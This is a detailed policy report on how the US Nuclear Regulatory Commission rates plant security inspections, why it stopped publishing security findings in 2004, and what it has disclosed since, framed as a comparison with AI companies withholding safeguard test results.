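# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Withholds Security Inspection Findings, and What That Suggests for Reporting on AI Safeguards

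## How the NRC rates plant security, and what it published before August 2004

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial nuclear power plants. Its inspectors check whether a plant could avoid an accident and whether its guards, alarms and barriers could stop an armed attack. The NRC publishes its safety findings, and until August 2004 it also published much of what it found on security. That month its staff, on the Commissioners' orders, removed the security results from the public website. The agency later released only cover letters and a rating that shows whether a problem was minor or worse, so the public has to take the rating largely on trust. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models ask for similar trust when they publish a conclusion about a model's safeguards, such as filters against misuse, but withhold the test results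 behind it.

### From an inspection to a colour

The NRC rates operating reactors through the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), which began in April 2000. The NRC's *ROP Framework* divides this oversight into three areas: reactor safety, radiation safety and "safeguards", which here means protection against sabotage and other security threats. These areas contain seven "cornerstones". Four belong to reactor safety: initiating events (those that could start an accident, such as unplanned shutdowns), mitigating systems (the emergency power and cooling equipment that would limit an accident), barrier integrity (whether the reactor coolant system and other barriers hold) and emergency preparedness. Two cover radiation safety, one for the public and one for plant workers. The seventh is security, which the NRC at first called physical protection.

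The NRC uses two kinds of evidence to assess each cornerstone. One is the performance indicator, a measure that the licensee (the company that holds the plant's operating licence) reports every quarter and the NRC rates by colour. Security started with three indicators, covering fitness for duty, personnel screening and the equipment that detects intruders at the perimeter. According to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), only the equipment indicator is still in use. The NRC dropped the other two in 2007 because its inspections already covered the same areas. The remaining indicator can turn white but never yellow or red, because the staff saw no risk basis for tying a given level of equipment failure to a plant shutdown.

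Indicators seldom show trouble in any cornerstone. A 2006 government investigation found that they were green more than 99 per cent of the time, according to *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has followed the ROP from its start. A plant's rating therefore depends almost entirely on the second kind of evidence, inspection findings.

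A finding starts as a performance deficiency, something the licensee did badly or failed to do. If inspectors judge it more than minor, the staff use a "significance determination process" to assign it one of four colours. Green means very low safety or security significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high.

The most demanding security inspection is the force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attacking team tests the plant's guards. The attackers play the "design basis threat", the NRC's definition of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. They try to reach a "target set", a group of equipment that the plant must protect to prevent serious damage to the reactor core. Around 2000 the NRC called these exercises the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation. In an autumn 2001 letter, the NRC described the evaluation as a series of aggressive scenarios meant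 to expose weaknesses so that the plant could correct them. The agency suspended the exercises after the 11 September 2001 attacks, began trying out a more realistic version in 2002, and in 2004 made them a routine inspection at each plant every three years.

*Joseph M. Farley Nuclear Plant* (Wert, 2001), a public report that an NRC official sent to the licensee, details the NRC's response to a failed exercise at the Farley plant in Alabama. In July 2000, mock attackers defeated part of the plant's defence and took a complete target set. The NRC first logged this as an unresolved item, then rated the finding white on 17 August 2001, thirteen months after the exercise. It did not treat the failure as a breach of its rules, so a plant can evidently comply with every requirement and still receive a white finding.

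Under the Action Matrix, the table that sets the NRC's level of response to findings and indicators, a white finding requires a supplemental inspection. An inspector normally stationed at another plant spent three days at Farley in November 2001, checking the company's own explanation of what had gone wrong. The company blamed its focus on compliance rather than improvement in security, and its failure to benchmark against other plants or use outside consultants. It had also missed a warning in a 1999 inspection report, which recorded the loss of two target sets, and had fixed only the specific items in that report. The inspector accepted the explanation as adequate but noted that the company had not explored two possible causes, the workload of the security force and the performance of the controllers who referee the drills. A management meeting in December completed the response that the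 matrix required.

A white finding is the least serious input that triggers any response. The Action Matrix has five columns, and a plant moves to the right as its findings become more numerous or more serious. UCS describes the columns in plain terms and counts the reactors in each during an average quarter of the first decade.

| Column | Plant performance | NRC response | Average reactors, 2000–2010 |
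|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee Response | Within the expected range | Normal inspections | 80 |
| Regulatory Response | A little below expectations in one cornerstone | More inspections | 17 |
| Degraded Cornerstone | A further drop, or decline in another cornerstone | Additional mandatory inspections | 4 |
| Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Deeper or broader decline | Further action | 2 |
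| Unacceptable Performance | Problems throughout the plant | Shutdown | 0 |

The manual for this step, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, now defines a degraded cornerstone as one with a single yellow input or at least three white ones at the same time, so the step from white to yellow is a large one for a licensee. Regional offices handle the milder responses, and senior managers from headquarters become involved in the last two columns.

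The colours rest partly on judgement, especially in security. The NRC's *Vermont Yankee* (2002), a routine inspection report on a plant in Vermont, shows how staff can rate a safety fault. For a failed steam valve, analysts took estimated failure rates for the remaining equipment, assumed that the fault had lasted 66 days, and calculated a risk low enough for green. There is no comparable failure rate for attackers. The inspector at Farley noted the "inherent difficulty of quantifying risk consequences in the security area", and did not require the company to try.

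UCS goes further and calls the colours subjective throughout. It reports accounts from people inside the NRC that managers had raised or lowered colours depending on how many inspectors were available. These accounts are anonymous and hard to check. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is firmer evidence that a rating can be wrong. In March 2002, workers there found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. A month later, the NRC presented its assessment of the previous year, which placed the plant among the best performers in the country. That was a safety rating whose findings were public, so publication had not been enough to make it accurate.

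On 3 April 2026 the Commission voted to refocus the security inspections behind the colour ratings, with about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. Force-on-force inspections had already gone from three exercises to two in 2014 and to one in 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) lists eight security procedures that the NRC is retiring, including those for access control, security training and the review of target sets. The Commission has also changed how findings are screened in the wider ROP, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Comparisons of finding counts from before and after 2026 will have to allow for both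 changes.

### Three classes of protected information

The NRC holds three classes of protected information, and the dispute over the 2004 decision concerns only one of them. The agency has never published everything it knows about plant security, and nobody in the dispute asked it to.

Classified information is the most familiar: national security secrets, and the "Restricted Data" that US law protects in the nuclear field.

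Safeguards Information is unclassified information that Congress protects by statute because it identifies the specific measures that guard nuclear material or a plant's vital equipment. The NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information*, a 2008 background paper, gives as examples the plant's security plan, the layout of its alarms, and the size, weapons, training and response times of its guard force. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of such details. But the section allows only "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect public health and safety or the common defence and security. The Commission must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage.

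Sensitive unclassified information is information the NRC withholds because it could help an attacker, even though it falls into neither of the other two classes. The Commission defines this class by policy and can change the definition. Under NRC regulations, final records are public unless they fall under a listed exemption or the agency has a compelling reason to withhold them.

The security findings that disappeared from public view in August 2004 belonged to this third class. In its basis document the NRC describes them as "non-safeguards, security-related inspection documents", which the staff then marked for official use only. Alarm layouts and guard numbers were secret both before and after that month. The change affected information such as the colour of a finding, the area it concerned and a few sentences of description, which remained after the staff had removed the secret details.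 The duty to restrict as little as possible is a condition on the NRC's power over Safeguards Information, so by its own terms it did not govern this decision.

### What the public could read

Before September 2001, nearly all information about security inspections and ratings was public, apart from the first two classes. According to the NRC's background paper, anyone could look up a plant's violations, findings, indicators and annual assessment online and compare them with those of similar plants. In June 2001 the NRC (2001) announced that it had posted assessment letters for all operating plants on its website.

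A finding at Vermont Yankee shows how much the NRC still disclosed after the 11 September attacks. Its inspectors had tested the plant from 20 to 23 August 2001, about three weeks before the attacks. They talked through attack scenarios in table-top drills, assessed tactical training and shooting, and ran four force-on-force drills. The table-top drills pointed to weaknesses in the plant's plan for responding to an attack, and two of the four force-on-force drills confirmed them.

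The licensee's chief nuclear officer, Balduzzi (2002), objected on its behalf in *Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation*, calling the first two live drills "entirely inconclusive" because of artificial conditions and controller errors. His covering letter is public, but the detailed evaluation he enclosed was Safeguards Information, and the NRC held the meeting on the dispute in private.

On 25 March 2002 the NRC (2002) issued a news release that rated the finding yellow. It gave the dates and make-up of the exercise, located the problem in the plant's response strategy, and explained the rating by describing the weaknesses as "generally predictable, repeatable and indicative of a broad programmatic problem". The release also set out the licensee's objections and the agency's answer. The regional administrator conceded that artificial conditions might have had some influence on the live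 drills, but said the drills still confirmed what the table-top work had already revealed. The agency withheld the exact nature of the weaknesses as Safeguards Information, but reported that the plant had immediately put compensatory measures (temporary protections used until a permanent fix) in place and that later reviews had found security satisfactory.

The same finding appeared on the ROP website. UCS (2008), in comments to the NRC, reproduced the table of findings for the third quarter of 2002, which shows Vermont Yankee's yellow in the security column alongside the colours for every other reactor. The entry for the finding described "response strategy weaknesses" and recorded that an NRC security specialist had confirmed the compensatory measures. A Vermont resident could learn that the plant's defence had failed a test, how seriously the NRC took the failure, and that inspectors had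 checked the interim remedy. The entry also gave any attacker the general area of the weakness, but the plant had already covered it. UCS considered that level of detail plainly acceptable even after 2001. Its case depends on the compensatory measures being as good as the NRC judged, which an outsider could not verify from the entry.

Other documents disclosed more. Farley's report, made public on 20 December 2001, three months after the attacks, listed a lack of training for "specific shooting challenges" and hardware vulnerabilities in the original target sets among the causes of the failure. Routine reports also had security sections. The NRC's May 2002 report on Vermont Yankee described how an inspector questioned five supervisors about recognising aberrant behaviour in staff, watched two vehicle searches and observed tests of the metal and explosives detectors. It recorded no findings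 of significance from these checks.

The NRC had considered the danger of this openness at least twice. UCS recalls considerable discussion, around 1999, of whether publishing security indicators and findings would give a saboteur too much information. The designers of the ROP concluded that the chosen indicators and the short descriptions of findings posed no undue risk. UCS sat on the panel that evaluated the ROP pilot, so it was well placed to know, though by 2008 it was also campaigning for the pages to be restored.

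The second review followed the attacks, when the NRC took down its whole website in October 2001. UCS misdates the removal to October 2002. Nextgov's *NRC shuts down Web site* (2001) reported at the time that other agencies had removed some pages but only the NRC had gone completely offline. The NRC's *Updated Chronology of Web Lite and ADAMS Pages* (2001), an internal email of 31 October 2001, records the removal that month and the return of a small part of the site on 17 October. In a letter that November, the chairman of the NRC (2001) described the review as part of an effort to thwart terrorists who were gathering information.

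The ROP pages took longer to return. On 18 October, the NRC (2001) listed the plant assessment page as under review. The performance indicators were still missing in early November, though NRC staff wanted the ROP material to be among the first to go back. By 6 March 2002, the NRC (2002) was again telling the public that it posted updated plant performance every quarter. According to UCS, the staff had meanwhile reviewed the security pages and confirmed their earlier judgement that the material gave potential enemies no undue insight. The NRC's records support this sequence of removal, review and return, but the account of the staff's reasoning comes only from UCS.

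Inspection reports became less open sometime after that. A Vermont Yankee report from 2003 still lists security among the areas NRC inspectors covered. The agency's own accounts differ on when the security reports were closed to the public. According to the 2008 background paper, the staff withdrew all security inspection and assessment information in August 2004. According to the basis document, the reports and their cover letters were already closed by then, as part of the earlier response to the attacks. If the basis document is right, the public's main remaining source on security at individual plants was the coloured tables and the short entries behind them, which the staff took down in August 2004.

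## The 2004 decision to withhold security findings

In spring 2002, with the oversight pages back online, the NRC's staff wrote a rule for what information to keep from terrorists. Security findings stayed public under that rule. In March 2004 the Commissioners ordered the staff to publish nothing about plants' security performance, and in May they adopted a new rule that made withholding information easier. The new rule cannot have been the formal basis for the order, which came first, but the NRC's 2008 background paper describes the two pieces of work as "parallel, but not independent".

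### The 2002 test

The rule came from Travers, the executive director for operations and the NRC's most senior staff official. In *Withholding Sensitive Homeland Security Information from the Public*, he proposed that staff withhold information only if its release could give an adversary "a clear and significant benefit" in a potential attack. General or marginally relevant information would stay public. Staff would weigh the drawbacks of withholding information against the benefits, and release it if the outcome was uncertain.

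Five kinds of material could meet the test:

- plant-specific information that would clearly help someone plan an assault
- weaknesses that would clearly be useful to terrorists
- construction details such as wall thicknesses
- information on how to breach a plant's key barriers
- the current state of equipment, where it would expose a vulnerability

The final version, a memorandum of 4 April 2002 (COMSECY-02-0015), also listed material that the NRC had already put back online because the public wanted it, including performance indicators, inspection findings, and failures in force-on-force exercises that the plant had since corrected. The staff had therefore considered the same information that the NRC began withholding in 2004, and had judged it safe to publish six months after the attacks. Reyes (2006) attached a copy of the memorandum to *Review of NRC's Handling of Sensitive Unclassified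 Information Following September 11, 2001*.

The Commissioners approved the criteria on 28 May 2002. In *Staff Requirements*, their secretary, Vietti-Cook (2002), told the staff to treat the criteria as a "work-in-progress" that might change as the new Office of Homeland Security settled its own definitions. At least one Commissioner, Nils Diaz, had thought the threshold was too high.

### The order of March 2004

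On 10 November 2003, Diaz, by then chairman, wrote to Travers about the transparency of security in the ROP and the need to revise the method for rating security findings. The staff answered on 5 February 2004 with SECY-04-0020, a paper on the treatment of physical protection. These dates come from NRC's *FOIA/PA-2004-0336* (2005), a list of records, including the paper, that the agency released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records.

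According to the NRC's background paper, the staff offered options ranging from publishing the same information as before September 2001 to removing the security cornerstone from the ROP and withholding all security-related information. On 29 March, the Commissioners ordered that security stay in the ROP, so inspectors would still make findings and assign colours, but that none of the results be public.

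The NRC was already withholding some results by then. It had redesigned its routine security inspections after the attacks and started the new version in February 2004. Slides from an NRC presentation describe the findings from these inspections as going through a "parallel, nonpublic reactor oversight process". The March order thus extended this practice to all security results.

### A lower threshold

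The process that changed the test for withholding information began in July 2003, when NRC staff sent the Commissioners a proposal that would have kept the existing test. In that paper, *Update on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information* (COMSECY-03-0036), Travers (2003) reported that the 2002 process had "generally worked well" and proposed only clarifications. The Commissioners did not settle the matter until May 2004, by which time two of the three had rejected the proposal.

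Diaz changed his earlier vote to a disapproval. He wanted the staff to replace "would clearly" and "clear and significant" with "could be useful" or "could reasonably be expected", which he thought would give the agency more flexibility and protect sensitive material more fully. He also wanted the guidance to match an interim rule on infrastructure information that the Department of Homeland Security had published in February 2004.

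Edward McGaffigan decided the matter by reversing his 2002 support for the stricter wording. He gave two reasons. The first was that other agencies had moved towards secrecy, especially the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose 2003 rule covered details of energy infrastructure that "could be useful" to someone planning an attack. He was also convinced that the NRC was putting sensitive documents in its online library, ADAMS. David Lochbaum of UCS had sent the staff several examples, mostly details of emergency response.

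Jeffrey Merrifield, the third Commissioner, disputed both points in a supplementary vote on 6 May 2004, attached to his copy of Travers's paper. He did not think the other agencies' rules required the change, because those rules also depended on factors such as whether the information was readily available. The energy commission's definition, as McGaffigan himself quoted it, supports Merrifield. It had four conditions, one that the information be useful to an attacker and another that it already be exempt from mandatory release under FOIA. Merrifield also believed that the old test, properly applied, would have kept most or all of Lochbaum's examples private. McGaffigan had conceded nearly as much, since he thought the emergency details met even the "would clearly be useful" standard. The examples were evidence that staff needed better training, but only weak evidence that the test was wrong.

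On 7 May the Commission decided against Merrifield and told the staff to withhold information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to terrorists in planning or carrying out an attack. He warned that licensing and emergency planning documents that the NRC had always published might now be withheld in full.

The new wording makes information easier to withhold in two ways. An official now has to find only that the information could reasonably be expected to help an attacker, not that it clearly would. The help also doesn't have to be significant, because "useful" sets no minimum. Oddly, the law sets a stricter test for Safeguards Information, the more sensitive class, where disclosure must threaten a significant increase in the likelihood of theft or sabotage. A detail too minor to qualify for that class could now be withheld under the easier test.

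### The announcement and the guidance

The public learned of the March order in August. The advocacy group Public Citizen cites a news release of 4 August 2004, headed "NRC Modifies Availability of Security Information for All Nuclear Plants". In a revised release dated 13 September, the NRC (2004) said it would keep inspecting security and informing state officials, local police and other federal agencies, but would no longer publish the results when it issued them. If anyone requested them under FOIA, the agency expected to withhold anything that could cause harm, using the law's exemptions. Diaz described "many months" of deliberation over how to balance openness against the risk of misuse.

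Detailed guidance on the new test followed on 19 October, when Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, sent the Commissioners the paper numbered SECY-04-0191. Reyes had succeeded Travers as head of the staff. He asked officials to consider five factors:

- which threats the information might assist
- how much harm an attack could do
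- how far the plant's security programme already protects the equipment concerned
- whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere
- whether others who hold it would keep it private

Reyes acknowledged that the weighing would involve subjective judgement. In his view, withholding design information might hinder an attacker, but how much depended on what the attacker already knew. Where information was already public, he thought strengthening a plant's security might sometimes be better than trying to hide the information.

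Whether the NRC withheld information could depend on context. It would release an analysis of how a building withstands high winds but withhold one of how the building fails under an explosive charge. It would publish evacuation routes because people need to know them for emergency planning. Information about weather, geology and the reactor's design also remained public.

Six days after Reyes sent the paper, the NRC closed public access to its ADAMS library to search it for sensitive documents, the second such closure since the 2001 attacks. The Commissioners voted on the guidance while the library was closed. *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Vietti-Cook, 2004) records three approvals. McGaffigan argued that no law obliged the NRC to volunteer sensitive unclassified information that could be useful to an adversary,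 and that it should not do so. Merrifield, who had opposed the new test in May, now thought the criteria struck the proper balance, but pressed the staff to write documents so that as much as possible could be public. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004), the formal approval sent to Reyes on 9 November, contains a milder form of Merrifield's advice and tells the staff to make sure that they remove any remaining questionable documents "this time". The NRC's web page *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, last updated in January 2023, still presents the guidance as the agency's approach, with a table of examples that the staff revise from time to time.

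### Three items under both tests

The effect of the change is easiest to see by taking the same items through both sets of guidance.

| Item | Under the 2002 guidance | Under the 2004 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Layout drawing of a plant | Withhold if it shows where safety equipment is; general descriptions stay public | Withhold if it shows equipment, doorways or stairways inside buildings; low-resolution site plans stay public |
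| Deficiency that the plant has corrected | Release, including corrected failures in force-on-force exercises | Release if it concerns safety; withhold if it concerns security |
| Colour of an inspection finding | Release for both safety and security | Release for safety; withhold for security |

The drawing fails both the old test and the new one, because a plan that shows the way to a vital pump would give an attacker a clear and significant benefit.

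The case for withholding corrected deficiencies is less clear. An attacker can no longer use a gap in a plant's defences once it has been fixed, so the staff in 2002 saw no clear benefit to an attacker in knowing about it. The record of an old gap might still reveal how the guards train or where they tend to be weak, which could make it "useful". But Reyes did not apply the same caution to safety information. If important safety equipment is out of service, the NRC usually delays releasing the information until it no longer describes the plant's current condition. The guidance sets no such time limit for security inspection findings, which remain withheld even after the repair.

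A colour contains the least information of the three. It does not tell an attacker where a weakness is or how to exploit it, so a colour alone seems unlikely to meet the 2002 test. It could arguably meet the 2004 wording, because someone choosing among dozens of plants might prefer one with a yellow finding to one with a clean record. Reyes did not work through that argument in his paper. He treated security information in the ROP as a category that the NRC already withheld, and applied the five factors mainly to engineering and licensing documents.

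### The reasons the NRC gave

Public Citizen sent the NRC six questions on 18 August 2004, two weeks after the announcement, beginning with what had prompted the review. The NRC replied on 19 November that the threat since September 2001 had influenced its policy and that "in hindsight" much of the security information it used to publish could reasonably aid people who meant harm. It did not name an incident, warning or new analysis. But it said its staff decide such matters in consultation with other federal agencies, including intelligence agencies, so it may have had grounds it could not publish.

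The NRC sent a second, more specific statement to people who had written to the chairman that autumn. NRC's *For the Record* (2004), a page for answering controversies and letter-writing campaigns, dates it to 16 November. The NRC argued that security findings, "even when generalized in a color-coded format", could lead terrorists to target the plants with areas needing improvement. This argument is about which plant terrorists would choose, so it applies even if a colour reveals nothing about how to attack. Its strength depends on whether the plant is still easier to attack when the finding is published. At Vermont Yankee, the compensatory measures came before the announcement.

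Public Citizen also asked who could overrule the agency. The NRC answered that it reported to congressional oversight committees, and that courts could review a refusal to release information once the requester had exhausted the agency's own appeals. It promised to publish an annual report on security performance across the industry.

The NRC stopped updating the security results on its website starting with the second quarter of 2004, but it left earlier results on the site's historical pages. It said that the data were old and had already circulated, and that plants had corrected the deficiencies. UCS found the Vermont Yankee entry still there in 2008.

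Only the first of those reasons is specific to the older findings. The other two would apply equally to a 2005 finding by 2007, because every finding ages and the NRC expects plants to correct every deficiency. Taken at face value, those two reasons support delaying publication, as with safety equipment that is out of service. In its letter, the NRC does not explain why it chose to withhold the findings indefinitely instead.

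### The mosaic argument

A more general argument for withholding information, which lawyers call the "mosaic" or "compilation" theory, is that facts that look harmless alone may help an enemy who combines them. A table of colours for every reactor, read alongside maps, news reports and old inspection records, might point to the weakest plant, even though a single colour reveals little. The NRC did not use the term in its 2004 explanations, but its worry about targeting was similar.

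The Commissioners took up the theory directly in March 2005, after the NRC had checked for sensitive information in a National Academy of Sciences report on the security of spent nuclear fuel. They set up a four-member task force and asked it how far the theory would let them withhold information. The task force answered in May in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (Cyr and Reyes, 2005).

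The task force started from the presidential order on classified information. Under that order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate facts do not, and that itself meets the standard for classification. Courts had accepted similar reasoning for unclassified records under several FOIA exemptions. In the case most similar to the NRC's colour ratings, a court let the customs service withhold data on cargo inspections at a seaport because someone could combine them with other known data to evade the law.

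But the task force also found that agencies across the government used the theory sparingly, and that the theory would not normally cover readily available information, particularly on the internet. By that reasoning, the NRC could not easily have used the theory to withdraw the older security findings that were already on its own website. This limit did not apply to new findings, because the public had never seen them.

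The task force also distinguished what the NRC chooses to publish from what it must release on request. When staff screened a document for the public library, they generally accepted or rejected it whole, so one sensitive passage could keep the entire document private. For a FOIA request, staff must review the document line by line and release everything that isn't exempt. Congress had not widened the exemptions since 2001, although the agency had tightened its own policy.

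For security inspections, the task force relied partly on an exemption for internal agency matters, which some courts had interpreted broadly to cover records that could help people get round the law. The task force warned that the scope of this reading was disputed and that no ruling in its favour had dealt with the kind of security information the NRC held. In Milner v. Department of the Navy (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the broad reading.

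### The dispute over motive

UCS did not believe the stated reasons. In its 2008 comments, UCS complained that the Commission had never publicly explained what new factor made it overturn the earlier reviews. UCS conjectured that "the most likely reason" was the Commissioners' fear of "bad press". Before September 2001, mock attackers had often destroyed a complete target set. The NRC was about to resume full-scale exercises in November 2004, and UCS thought it did not want the public to see the same poor results after the September 11 attacks.

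The timing gives it some support. Public Citizen noted in 2004 that the August decision would cover the new exercises, and that the NRC's revised design basis threat would take full effect on 29 October. The NRC says the exercises resumed in 2003, probably referring to the trial versions. If so, the Commissioners had some idea of how plants were performing when they gave the March order.

Other evidence suggests a sincere concern about security. Diaz had objected to the 2002 threshold long before the full exercises were due to resume. The closure of ADAMS in October 2004 also blocked access to engineering and licensing documents unrelated to mock attacks. The Commissioners who voted for the looser test in spring 2004 wrote about terrorists, other agencies' rules and mistakes in the document library, not about publicity.

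But those votes concerned the general test. The voting record on SECY-04-0020, the paper that led to the March order, bears more directly on motive. The NRC's list of released records shows that this voting record had been available since March 2005. UCS cites nothing from it and bases its conjecture on timing. UCS is right that the NRC never identified what had changed since 2002, but it goes too far in claiming that the agency gave no reasons. Both explanations could be true, since a Commissioner could have believed that a yellow finding might attract terrorists and also have been relieved that it would not reach the newspapers.

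## What the NRC has released since 2006

For 21 months after August 2004, the NRC published no new results from security inspections at individual plants. In August 2005 the Commissioners approved a separate method for assessing plants' security performance, and in the same memorandum asked the staff for options for "making further progress on openness". They asked in particular whether the NRC could publish inspection reports once a plant had completed its long-term repairs.

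### Cover letters from 2006

Reyes answered on 14 February 2006 with the NRC's *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process*, a staff paper numbered SECY-06-0036. He reported many complaints from outside groups about how little they could learn, and conceded that the restrictions had made it hard for the staff to meet the agency's goal of openness. He gave the Commissioners four choices.

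| Choice | What the public would see | Extra staff needed | Main drawback, in the staff's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing about individual plants | None | The NRC might appear to favour secrecy too heavily |
| Letter without results | The plant, the date, and a sentence that "neither confirms nor denies" any deficiency | None | Little or no information about performance |
| Letter with results | The plant, the date, whether there were findings, the areas they affected, and an assurance that the licensee had corrected or compensated for them | 1 | More information for a potential terrorist |
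| Redacted report | An edited inspection report, once inspectors had verified the permanent repair | 6 | A lot of work for a small gain in openness |

The staff recommended the letter with results. They thought it would give licensees another reason to improve, and expected that one additional employee could do the work on about 160 security reports a year. They accepted that readers could use the letters to roughly track a plant's record, but did not believe this would help anyone exploit a weakness.

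Under the recommendation, if an attacker might be able to exploit a weakness that the licensee had addressed only with compensatory measures, the NRC would withhold the letter and not disclose that the inspection had taken place until the licensee had made a permanent repair and inspectors had verified it. The staff's examples were significant failures in intrusion detection or in the guards' response to an attack. The public would therefore wait longest to hear about some of the most serious problems. This was stricter than the NRC's practice in March 2002, when it announced Vermont Yankee's yellow finding and reported compensatory measures as the remedy.

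The rule also makes a missing letter hard to interpret. The NRC kept its inspection schedules secret, so an outsider could not tell whether a letter was late or there had been no inspection. Gaps in the report numbers may provide a clue. In an archived copy of the NRC's *ROP List of Security Inspection Report Cover Letters*, the entries for the Arkansas Nuclear One plant include 2007401 and 2007403 but not 2007402. The missing number could belong to a letter the NRC held back, but it could equally be one the agency never used.

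The staff's case against redacted reports was weaker. Six extra employees for 160 reports is about two weeks' work per report, although the estimate also covered training, new guidance and dealing with the press. The staff called the redacted reports "of marginal value" because most of the useful content would have to be removed. But the NRC's own policy on sensitive information required those removals, and the Commissioners could change that policy.

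The paper gives a reason, missing from the NRC's public explanations in 2004, for keeping a weakness secret after its repair. The regulation on Safeguards Information allowed the NRC to release details of a weakness once the licensee had corrected it. However, the agency's internal guide of September 2005 generally advised against this because another plant might have the same weakness, undetected. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how attackers got past a particular kind of fence, but not to withhold a finding's colour, which gives no information about the weakness.

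On 4 April 2006 the NRC (2006) announced that the Commission had approved the staff's recommendation. The agency began making letters public on 8 May. It explained the practice to licensees in Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-08, which the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* dates to 12 June.

The letters changed over the next two years. In 2007, according to the NRC's background paper, the staff began to disclose whether a finding had a "cross-cutting aspect", an underlying cause that can affect many parts of a plant's work. The three kinds are human performance, the way the plant identifies and resolves problems, and whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. In slides for a public meeting in September 2008, the NRC (2008) listed what a letter then contained:

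- the dates of the inspection
- the number of green findings
- whether there were any findings greater than green, but not how many
- whether a finding had a cross-cutting aspect
- whether the NRC or the licensee had identified the problem

The letters omitted the area of security that a finding concerned, although the staff had proposed in 2006 to include it. A finding like Vermont Yankee's would have appeared in such a letter as "greater than green." Readers would not have learned that it was yellow, that it concerned the plant's response to an attack, or that it came from an exercise with mock attackers.

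### The proposal that failed in 2009

In October 2007 the NRC staff told the Commissioners that they were considering disclosing more, and in July 2008 the agency formally asked for public comment. Its notice described cover letters as available for "the majority of" security inspections, which fits a rule of withholding some letters. Four public meetings followed. At the meeting in Rockville, Maryland, the NRC gave two reasons for releasing more: plants had several layers of protection, and the agency had been "conservative in information control" since the 2001 attacks.

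R. W. Borchardt, who had succeeded Reyes as head of the staff, sent the Commissioners the resulting paper on 24 November 2008. SECY-08-0185, the NRC's *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (2008), set three criteria for releasing information about a plant's security performance:

- The release must comply with the law and the NRC's regulations.
- The information must not disclose a vulnerability at one plant or at plants in general, and must not help anyone plan or carry out an attack. The licensee must also have adequately corrected the problem or compensated for it.
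- The release must help an average reader understand how the NRC handles security findings or assesses a plant's past performance.

The 2006 rule had required a permanent repair before the NRC released a letter about an exploitable weakness. The second criterion replaced that requirement with adequate compensation for the weakness. It still barred the release of information that would help an attacker, so the staff could have delayed some releases.

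Borchardt offered three options. The NRC could keep the existing letters, which the staff considered a reasonable choice. It could publish much more about each finding while continuing to assess safety and security separately. Or it could return security fully to the ROP, with one Action Matrix for both safety and security, and release redacted inspection reports and procedures to the public.

The staff recommended the middle course. Each cover letter would give the colour of every finding, whether the inspection was a force-on-force exercise, and which of five areas the finding concerned: physical protection systems, access authorisation (screening people), access control (searching and identifying them), response to an attack, or the control of nuclear material. The NRC would also publish a security version of the Action Matrix and each plant's results on the equipment indicator, and add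 similar detail to its annual report to Congress.

This would have restored much of what the public could read before August 2004, though without the short description of each finding. The staff expected to do it within the existing budget. Full reintegration would have taken the equivalent of 3.1 full-time staff to set up, and another 3.2 each year to redact reports. The staff thought full reintegration would do little to increase openness because they would still have to withhold the sensitive details, but they kept it as a longer-range goal.

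The recommendation conflicts with the NRC's position of November 2004, when the agency argued that even colour-coded findings could lead terrorists to choose plants that needed improvement. Four years later, its staff concluded that publishing the plant, the colour and the area would not aid an attack. They had considered both the looser 2004 test for withholding and the stricter one from 2002. They had also informed the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Coast Guard and the Department of Energy of the initiative, and reported no objections. The staff did not answer the targeting argument directly, but their condition that the licensee first correct or compensate for the problem partly addresses it, because a plant that has done so should no longer be an easier target.

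The Commissioners split two to two on the proposal, with the fifth seat vacant. A tie counts as a rejection under NRC rules, according to *NRC Stalemates on Security Improvements* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had supported the proposal. Within two weeks the Commissioners tied again, on a staff proposal to make plants defend against a larger and better-armed attacking force.

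POGO did not report how each commissioner voted or why, and the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2008* gives only the date of the voting record, 21 January 2009. The result is therefore weak evidence that the Commission thought colours were too dangerous to publish. Withholding continued because it was already the policy and ending it required a majority.

### "Blue" findings from 2012

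The next change came from a concern about how the NRC responded to poor performance. Since the 2004 order, the agency had entered safety problems in one Action Matrix and security problems in another. The NRC explained in a post on its blog, reproduced in Kearney (2012), that it had separated them to limit what anyone could deduce about plants' vulnerabilities. In June 2011 the staff's paper SECY-11-0073 proposed recombining the two matrices, and the Commission agreed on 20 July.

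According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Security Assessment Program* (2012), the notice that discontinued the separate method, the staff's reason was that two assessments could constrain the agency's response. A plant with one yellow finding in safety and another in security would have one degraded cornerstone on each separate matrix but two on a single matrix, which is enough to put it in the "Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone" column and bring a stronger response.

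To put security back into a public matrix, the NRC had to show something about security findings on its website. In March 2012 the NRC (2012) announced that security findings of very low significance would appear there as green and all others as "blue", though the agency would still rate those others white, yellow or red internally. The change took effect on 1 July and first appeared in a quarterly update in August.

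The 2012 system adopted some of the staff's 2008 recommendation but left out the details of individual findings.

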